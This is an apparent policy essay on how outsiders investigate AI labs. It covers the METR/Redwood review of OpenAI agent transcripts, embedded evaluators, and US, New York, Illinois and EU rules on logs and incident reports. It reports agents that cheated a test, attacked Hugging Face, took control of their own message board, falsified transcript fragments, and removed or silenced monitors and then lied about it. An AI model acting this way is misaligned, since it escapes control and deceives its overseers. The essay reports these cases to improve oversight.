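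AI companies and their governments would have similar fears. Footage of a data centre could reveal how many chips it has, how they are connected, and where the guards stand, which would help an attacker. Pointing the cameras at doors and equipment instead of screens would protect some of this information. The footage could also stay on site under both parties' seals, so that inspectors viewed it there and left with only their conclusions. But as Iran's case shows, the host can then stop inspectors from ever viewing it. Keeping an encrypted copy elsewhere, which neither side could open alone, might reduce that risk. Baker and colleagues also want protections against the verifiers, because a body that oversees everyone's AI could abuse its power.

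Staff object for a different reason. A camera installed to protect the chips also records when employees arrive and how long they talk to colleagues. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a supermarket's hidden cameras, which had filmed its tills for ten days because of serious suspicions of theft. The court reasoned that employees can expect a very high degree of privacy in toilets and cloakrooms, a high degree in closed offices, and much less in places that colleagues or the public can see.

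By that standard, a lab has a good case for cameras at the entrances to its server rooms and a weak one for cameras over researchers' desks. Few people work in the server rooms, and the lab can tell them about the cameras in advance. As with transcripts, the lab could keep the footage for a fixed period and promise not to use it to judge its staff. That promise is easier to believe if the managers who assess the staff can't view the footage.

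## Outside investigators and their access to lab records

Outsiders usually need an AI lab's permission to read its transcripts, and the lab can attach conditions, whereas IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites under agreements that governments signed. OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders permission several times in 2026, on different terms each time. The most detailed public account of such terms comes from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI invited them to carry out after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

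### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July. Eight days later it reached an agreement with the investigators, who started at its offices that evening. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who joined them under a contract with METR. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total.

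The agreement limited Wijk and colleagues to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. The first six resemble questions in a plan METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question is fair, since perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, but it also shifts attention from the models to the test.

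Under the agreement, the investigators could not ask three questions from METR's plan: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It chose the start date because a model first gained administrator control of the package server that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are sensible for studying one attack, but they left out the message boards that agents had built during training in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. According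 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", an allegation that an investigation of one week in July can't test.

Within these limits, Wijk and colleagues traced how the agents worked together to cheat the test and then attack Hugging Face. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found none that had tried to alert a human.

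### How the investigators found out what was missing

The investigators had two records to work from, a copy of the main message board and a set of transcripts. OpenAI's staff had put together the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and part of the message board, then about 200 more transcripts and the full board | Nothing with confidence |
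| 5–6 August | Explanations of how it had put the data together | How the agents reasoned, but also that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | The order of events and who worked with whom, from slightly over 90 percent of the activity on the board |

The investigators found the gap in the transcripts by comparing them with the message board. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, and 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face. They then searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

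There is no sign that OpenAI was hiding the missing data. On 3 August the investigators had offered it a choice between supplying more complete data and publishing sooner with a warning about the gaps. OpenAI chose to publish sooner, saying that collecting the data would take substantial time. After the test showed how much was missing, OpenAI put together a larger set using a simple search for ExploitGym runs that mentioned the board.

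The investigators repeated their test on the new set, and this time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely agent behind six more. Because only one message was unexplained, the agents in the set probably wrote at least 95 percent of the messages on the board. The investigators estimated that they had captured a slightly smaller share of the activity, because many transcripts had small pieces missing.

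Without the message board, the investigators would have had no good way to tell how incomplete the first transcripts were. The extra data also changed the findings. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, so a report published in early August would not have included this.

The investigators only lightly checked OpenAI's estimate of how much the agents had communicated outside the main board. They also couldn't run the research model that made up about 95 percent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This meant they couldn't restart it from chosen points in its transcripts, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5.

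The investigators also had too much text to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the average was three million, one person would need about a century of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts. So the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was often written from the point of view of the agent being analyzed. In one case, it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

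### Redaction and independence

The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each removal. According to a statement at the top of the report, nothing important is missing without a mark. METR had used a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

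Readers can learn some of what OpenAI removed from the public version. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it trained the research model. It commented on drafts for more than three weeks, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI's own report drew on the investigators' work, but they did not see that report before both came out on 26 August.

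Critics argue that a report produced on these terms isn't independent, however good it is. If a company dislikes the findings, it can remove passages, refuse access after the next incident or stop providing free computing power. Some critics want investigators to have the same authority as the NTSB, which did not need Uber's approval to publish its findings.

The investigators' own account supports part of this criticism. They write in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and they knew that their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

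Those conclusions were not especially favorable to OpenAI. They contradicted the company's first explanation of why the agents had attacked, and the report includes the embarrassing history of the incomplete transcripts. The redaction statement also offers some protection, because the investigators could tell readers if OpenAI removed something important. It does not protect against gentler pressure on the report's tone. The list of questions probably restricted the report more than the redactions did. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the company had no need to remove findings about them.

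These terms were better than those METR had received two months earlier. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. A company with that power can block a whole report, while one that can only redact non-public information must leave the rest.

### Three weeks inside the monitoring system

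METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

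The pilot gave researchers deeper access to OpenAI's systems than the Hugging Face investigators had, but the public learned much less from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose the redacted material on their own. They said they expected future reviews to be more transparent.

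A detailed list of a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone trying to avoid it, which is a good reason to keep most of such a report private. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of the system. But the reviewers could still have disclosed that OpenAI had removed a passage without revealing what was in it.

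OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every problem that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. When a review ends before the repairs are finished, outsiders must again rely on the company's own account of them.

### Embedded evaluators

Both projects had an end date, and one began only after an attack. Embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside a lab with access close to an employee's, could notice problems earlier. Anthropic pledged in September to bring them in. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September, with "employee-like access".

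Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

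A group of evaluators objected to this kind of arrangement in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. The concern is reasonable even if Faculty's staff do honest work. A harsh finding could cost Accenture its evaluation fee and damage a partnership it hopes to profit from. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but American law restricts what else those auditors can sell them.

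Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic would not pay these nonprofits a fee, but they would still need its permission to work there.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
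|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access to agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run; a second assessment, of the monitors, was still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
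| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can also redact the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects what readers can judge, a right that METR and Redwood did not have in the pilot.

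The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

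Requiring confirmation protects readers from office gossip, but requiring OpenAI's involvement before a conversation is harder to defend, because the employee most worth hearing from may not want her managers to know she is talking. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Without Slack, even an employee would struggle to do her job, let alone discover that one team had noticed a message board in May and never told the people responding to incidents.

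In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers the projects worthwhile but well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

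Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. Another, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason for firing the three was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. It is unclear whether that was justified, but the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, even when they have permission to talk.

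The METR assessment is narrow but valuable to outsiders. METR can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest training run, and it chooses what to look for within that run, which is an improvement on a fixed list of seven questions. The assessment also brings METR closer to studying how training produces bad behaviour, a subject the July agreement had excluded.

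### The risk of leaks to rivals

The Straits Times reported that AI companies worry evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors. The worry has some basis, since METR has worked with several rival labs and Apollo's researchers will see unreleased models and training data. An evaluator who remembers which training method worked could leak it without copying a file.

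The precautions can also make the findings less reliable. The Hugging Face investigators did part of their writing away from OpenAI's offices, without access to the transcripts. They weren't sure they had correctly joined two halves of one message, and they couldn't confirm whether an agent had run a risky experiment it had apparently decided on. Labs could avoid such problems by giving investigators a last day on site to check the final draft against the records.

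Much of what a lab wants to protect has little bearing on safety. Readers don't need to know how much computing power OpenAI gave each agent to understand why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Training methods are harder to decide about, because they can be both a company's most valuable secret and the cause of the misbehaviour. An evaluator could examine them privately and publish only a conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, which makes the commercial ties in the open letter more important.

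### What makes a review worth having

Reviewers need to be able to follow evidence outside the agreed scope. An investigator who finds an earlier message board should be able to ask for the transcripts from that month, or at least report that the company refused. Reviewers also need access to some records and people that the company didn't select, since otherwise they can't tell whether the selection was fair.

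Outside reviewers can depend on a lab financially even when they charge it no fee. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies provide access and tokens. The six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits, all from OpenAI. Few nonprofits could afford that for every serious incident. Labs could instead pay into a common fund that someone else distributes, so that no single company could cut off a reviewer's budget after a bad report.

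Reviewers should at least be able to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, and to tell readers when a redaction weakens the evidence for those conclusions, even if they can't publish every detail.

Good access terms do little to help investigators if the records are poor, and even OpenAI's unusually full records had gaps. The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. They then tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The agents worked in closed-off software environments called containers, and container resets had erased the records of an estimated 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board.

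OpenAI made the investigators' copy of the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the board and could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that this had materially changed the record, but they couldn't rule it out. Daily copies, stored where the agents had no access, would have let the investigators check.

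## Laws and official guidance on records and internal use

METR and Redwood could read OpenAI's transcripts only because OpenAI chose to keep them and invited the two groups in. Several governments now regulate the most capable AI models, and some of their rules cover models that a company uses only internally. The table shows what each law or piece of guidance requires and whether it is binding.

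| Instrument | Status | Covers models used only inside the company? | Requires logs? | Requires incident reports? | Lets outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Yes | No | Within 15 days of discovery | No, but the state receives summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | Within 72 hours | No, but the state receives summaries and registers developers |
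| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027, with most duties operating by 2028 | Yes | No known duty to log every run | Within 72 hours | Yes, through a yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Binding, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the use is high-risk | Yes, for at least six months | Yes, for serious incidents | Authorities can request the logs |
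| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025; the Code of Practice is voluntary | Often, with exceptions | No general duty to log every run | Yes, for serious incidents | Authorities can request information |
| Ten US federal practices | Voluntary | Yes | Recommends them | Only where another law does | Recommends outside auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Covers companies' internal controls | No legal duty | No legal duty | Provides for an outside auditor |
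| US Senate bill S. 5601 | Not law | Probably | No | Would require some within 72 hours | The Pentagon would receive reports |

### What California requires

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law covers a company that trains such a model even if the company never releases it.

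Each large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control in that incident. An agent that uses an engineer's password to repair a training job would rarely come close to meeting this definition.

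Every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The public can't read these summaries. A bill analysis from the Legislature lists this confidentiality among the changes that narrowed the bill before it passed. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The lower maximum is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

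SB 53 does not require developers to keep logs. Its only retention rule applies to documents they publish. A developer that redacts a passage must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the rule does not require it to keep the transcripts behind that passage.

### When a model works against its monitor

California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is closer to the cases at OpenAI and has several conditions:

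- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's Astra agent removed a monitor in October. An OpenAI researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA said the agent then "lied" about it. The agent was doing ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations does not apply. The lie came after the removal but could still have helped keep the monitor off.

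The last condition is much harder to meet. Nothing suggests that 50 lives or a billion dollars were at stake in a routine coding job, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it had nothing to report. One could argue that a model that will remove monitors and lie about it raises the risk of everything else it does, but the law doesn't specify how to measure that increase. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

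The deadline also has no effect if a company isn't looking for break-ins, because it starts only when the company discovers one. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins within a week of discovering them, well inside a 15-day deadline. But a record of Anthropic's fourth break-in had been in its files for about seven months before the company noticed it, and the deadline would not have started until then.

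### Who may speak up

An employee may notice that a monitor is off before any regulator does. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing "covered employees" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

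Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who finds a disconnected monitor while fixing something else may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports what she reasonably believes to be illegal, but leaving a monitor off may be legal. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections, though outside firms help run some of the riskiest tests. Anthropic's first three break-ins all happened in tests run by a partner company.

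### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, which she signed the following March, brought the act closer to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write and enforce rules.

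The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats most of California's wording on internal use, critical safety incidents and the retention of blacked-out passages. New York's deadlines are stricter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The second starting point could matter in a case like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, when staff knew what the agents were doing but didn't treat it as an emergency. It is less clear whether a developer has "learned" anything from a transcript that nobody has read. New York's regulator must also agree before a developer can depart from the three-month schedule for summaries.

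The version that Hochul first signed required large developers to keep details of their tests and results while a model was deployed and for five years afterward, so that outsiders could repeat the tests. The amendments repealed this requirement before it took effect. The requirement would have done little for models that were never deployed, but it was the closest any of the three states came to protecting evaluation records. The final act also does not require third-party audits or include whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

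Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first US law to require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party. California's SB 53 does not require such audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required them starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

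Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents started breaking into Hugging Face five days later. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though MS Law Group expected most of the practical duties to begin by 2028 (*Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, 2026).

An audit could create a record-keeping duty indirectly. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Illinois requires a framework that covers risks from internal use. If a lab's framework promises to monitor all its internal agents, an auditor will want evidence that it did, and the lab will have trouble providing any without logs. But a lab whose framework promises little can pass with few records. Audit firms may also have commercial ties to the labs, an objection critics also raised about embedded evaluators.

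### The European Union's logging rule

Among the laws in the table, only the EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

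These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A lab that used a model to sort job applications in its Paris office would have to keep that system's logs, but the rule would probably not cover a coding agent or a hacking evaluation there. Even where the rule applies, six months of logs would be slightly too little for a problem like Anthropic's fourth break-in.

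A different set of rules covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Kwon and Casper go through several provisions that determine whether these rules apply to a model used only inside the company. Nobody has yet tested these provisions in court.

The act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which suggests that it applies to internal deployment. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system until it goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper read this exemption as ending once staff start using the system for real work. Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but they don't think a commercial lab could use this exemption for a model that speeds up its product development.

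The rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model "on the market", which a lab doesn't do with an internal one. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, brings in some internal models by treating a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But it makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that its research agent fits the exception, and a regulator could answer that an agent which writes the code for the lab's next product is essential to that product. Neither side could be sure of winning, because recitals guide how courts read a law but do not create duties.

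The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Developers who sign it commit to assessing serious risks across a model's whole life, including before release, and to reporting serious incidents such as major cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. They also commit to updating their reports when a model changes materially, for example when it gets new tools. But the detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market. For an internal model, Kwon and Casper write, the authorities mainly receive the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

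### Federal advice after the summer's attacks

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The document uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the advice is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

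The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits on its task or the measures that ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take those actions. The definition does not require a death or a billion dollars at risk. The Astra agent's removal of the monitor and the Sol agent's silencing of safety alerts would both very likely qualify. The agencies also have a category for near-misses, which the state laws lack.

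A summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) shows that several of the practices address problems investigators encountered at OpenAI.

- Companies should keep tamper-resistant logs with the time of each action. OpenAI's transcripts lacked those times.
- Models from a different family should cross-check the findings of an investigation. Wijk and colleagues gave most of their reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating.
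- Agents should have no access to the monitoring processes or the logs. OpenAI's agents had administrator control of the system that held their message board.
- Before restarting after an incident, a company should confirm that its monitors and containment work, and that they would have caught the incident. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in July after repairing its package server, and agents soon got out again.

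The agencies also recommend a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. None of the state laws is this specific. But a company can ignore all ten practices without penalty, and the document does not replace any existing legal duty to report a cyberattack.

NIST plans more guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency will examine how monitoring and logging need to change for AI, and may then update its general guide to managing logs.

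The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on the same day. It would apply to companies that have or want at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts for AI, and that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have to describe their security measures, including those against insiders, recertify the information at least every 90 days, and report anything that posed an acute national security risk within 72 hours. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) notes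 that both chambers and the president would have to approve the bill, which was with the Senate Armed Services Committee in October. The bill mainly covers theft, espionage and sabotage, so companies might not have to report an agent that quietly turned off its own monitor.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper argue in a January 2026 paper that these laws still reflect how governments regulate ordinary products. A manufacturer develops a product, a regulator or the manufacturer checks it, and then it goes on sale. An internal AI model may never go on sale, and the company can use it while still changing it. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps.

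California and New York require developers to review a model's risks before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how heavily the company relies on the results. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, leaves a larger gap. It would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but it would ban only non-compliant "deployment", which it defines as release outside the developer's custody.

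The problem with "extensively" affects less of SB 53 than the paper suggests. The word appears only in the rule about reviewing risks before a decision. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries to the state have no such threshold, so a developer can't escape them by claiming that only a few people use the model.

The second gap is timing. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to count as material under the company's own criteria. The next quarterly summary might mention this, but the system would have changed again by the time anyone read it.

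The third gap, probably the hardest to close, is that regulators don't know which internal models exist. A regulator usually establishes that a law covers a company before demanding its records, but with an internal model, the evidence that the law applies is in those records. New York's register helps by identifying developers, but it doesn't list their models. The summaries leave out the underlying data, and neither state can independently verify them. Illinois's audit requirement, passed after the paper came out, partly answers this objection.

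Kwon and Casper analyse legal texts and don't present a case in which a company used one of these gaps to avoid a duty. They also describe the possible remedies as trade-offs. For example, a law could apply once a model does important work or has access to sensitive systems, but regulators would depend on the company to report that. A limit based on the computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Another option is to require auditable records of changes to a model, its evaluations and any incidents, but regulators would need staff who could understand them.

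### A model that never leaves the building

A hypothetical example shows how much the gaps matter. A lab in San Francisco has $2 billion in yearly revenue and trains a model above California's computing threshold. It never releases the model, but 300 employees use it as a coding agent with access to company servers. In the second week, an engineer disconnects the monitor because it keeps stalling her jobs, and nobody reconnects it for four months. The lab deletes transcripts after 30 days, and nobody knows of any harm.

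California's law applies because the lab trained the model. The lab doesn't have to publish a transparency report, since that duty starts only when a company makes a model available to others. Sharing the model with an outside tester wouldn't change this, because access for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

Whether the lab broke the law by leaving the monitor off depends mostly on its own framework. If the lab promised there to monitor all internal agents, it has failed to comply with its framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't specify whether four months without a monitor is one violation or many. If the lab promised monitoring only "where appropriate", it probably hasn't broken the law.

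A summary sent to the state that describes the monitor as a working safeguard may also be a materially misleading statement about how the lab manages catastrophic risk. But the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The person who wrote the summary may not have known the monitor was disconnected, so poor internal communication could help the lab's defence.

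The engineer disconnecting the monitor is not a critical safety incident, because the definition covers what a model does to its developer's monitoring, not what a person does. If the agent had tricked her into disconnecting it, and this had materially increased the catastrophic risk, the lab might have to report that. But the lab would probably not find out, because it would have no monitor and no transcripts older than 30 days. Deleting the transcripts is also legal, unless the lab expected a lawsuit.

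The results would be much the same under New York's law from January 2027 if the lab developed or ran the model partly in that state. The lab would also have to register, but it would not have to list its internal models. In Illinois, an auditor might discover the gap by asking for evidence of monitoring. The EU's AI Act probably wouldn't apply if the lab used the model and its output only in California. If staff in an EU office used it, the lab might come under the rules for general-purpose models, depending on how a court read Recital 97. Articles 12 and 19, which require logs for high-risk systems, are unlikely to apply to a coding agent.

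The lab has ignored several of the ten federal practices, but those are voluntary, so its clearest legal risk comes from breaking a promise in its own framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise other labs to promise less in theirs.

### Advice or law

The best argument for voluntary practice is that it can adapt faster than law. The three agencies published detailed advice about escaping agents three months after the attack on Hugging Face. New York's law will take effect more than a year after the governor first signed it, and the EU has postponed its logging rule before applying it. Monitoring methods also change quickly. OpenAI replaced or extended its monitors several times in 2026, so a law that prescribed the March version would already be out of date.

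Companies may also be more open when they don't fear a penalty. The federal practices encourage them to share near-misses, which no state law requires them to report. If each near-miss could lead to a fine, a company would have a reason to define "near-miss" narrowly or to avoid looking for them.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, policy researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues add that a government can regulate badly. They see a case for preparing now, but they want measures that governments would have little reason to regret if the feared risks never appear, and that avoid creating a regulator likely to misuse its power. Transparency is first on their list of areas for action.

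The first argument for legal duties is that some companies don't act voluntarily. GovAI knew of only two companies that had published accounts of how they monitor internal agents. Monitoring also takes computing power, which a rival that skips it can spend on research. A purely voluntary system therefore systematically disadvantages more cautious labs, which Fist and colleagues want policies to avoid.

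The events of 2026 also support legal duties. OpenAI and Anthropic both had monitors, but extended them to risky evaluations only after agents had attacked other organisations. A law might not have prevented this, since none of the laws in the table would clearly have required a monitor on ExploitGym. But a company required to account for its unmonitored work every three months would have had a reason to list that work.

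Voluntary advice can also gain legal force over time. The National Law Review article predicts that the ten practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If an agent damages another business, that business's lawyers could point out that the developer left its monitor off against federal advice. That would help the victim only after the damage was done, and the developer's missing logs could still make the case hard to prove.

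A law can protect records without specifying a monitoring method. It could require developers to note when each internal model was in use, whether a monitor was running and who turned it off, and keep those notes for at least a year. This would cost very little compared with monitoring itself and reveal few trade secrets. In the San Francisco example, an auditor could see the four-month gap from a single line with the date and the engineer's name, even though the lab had already deleted most of the transcripts.
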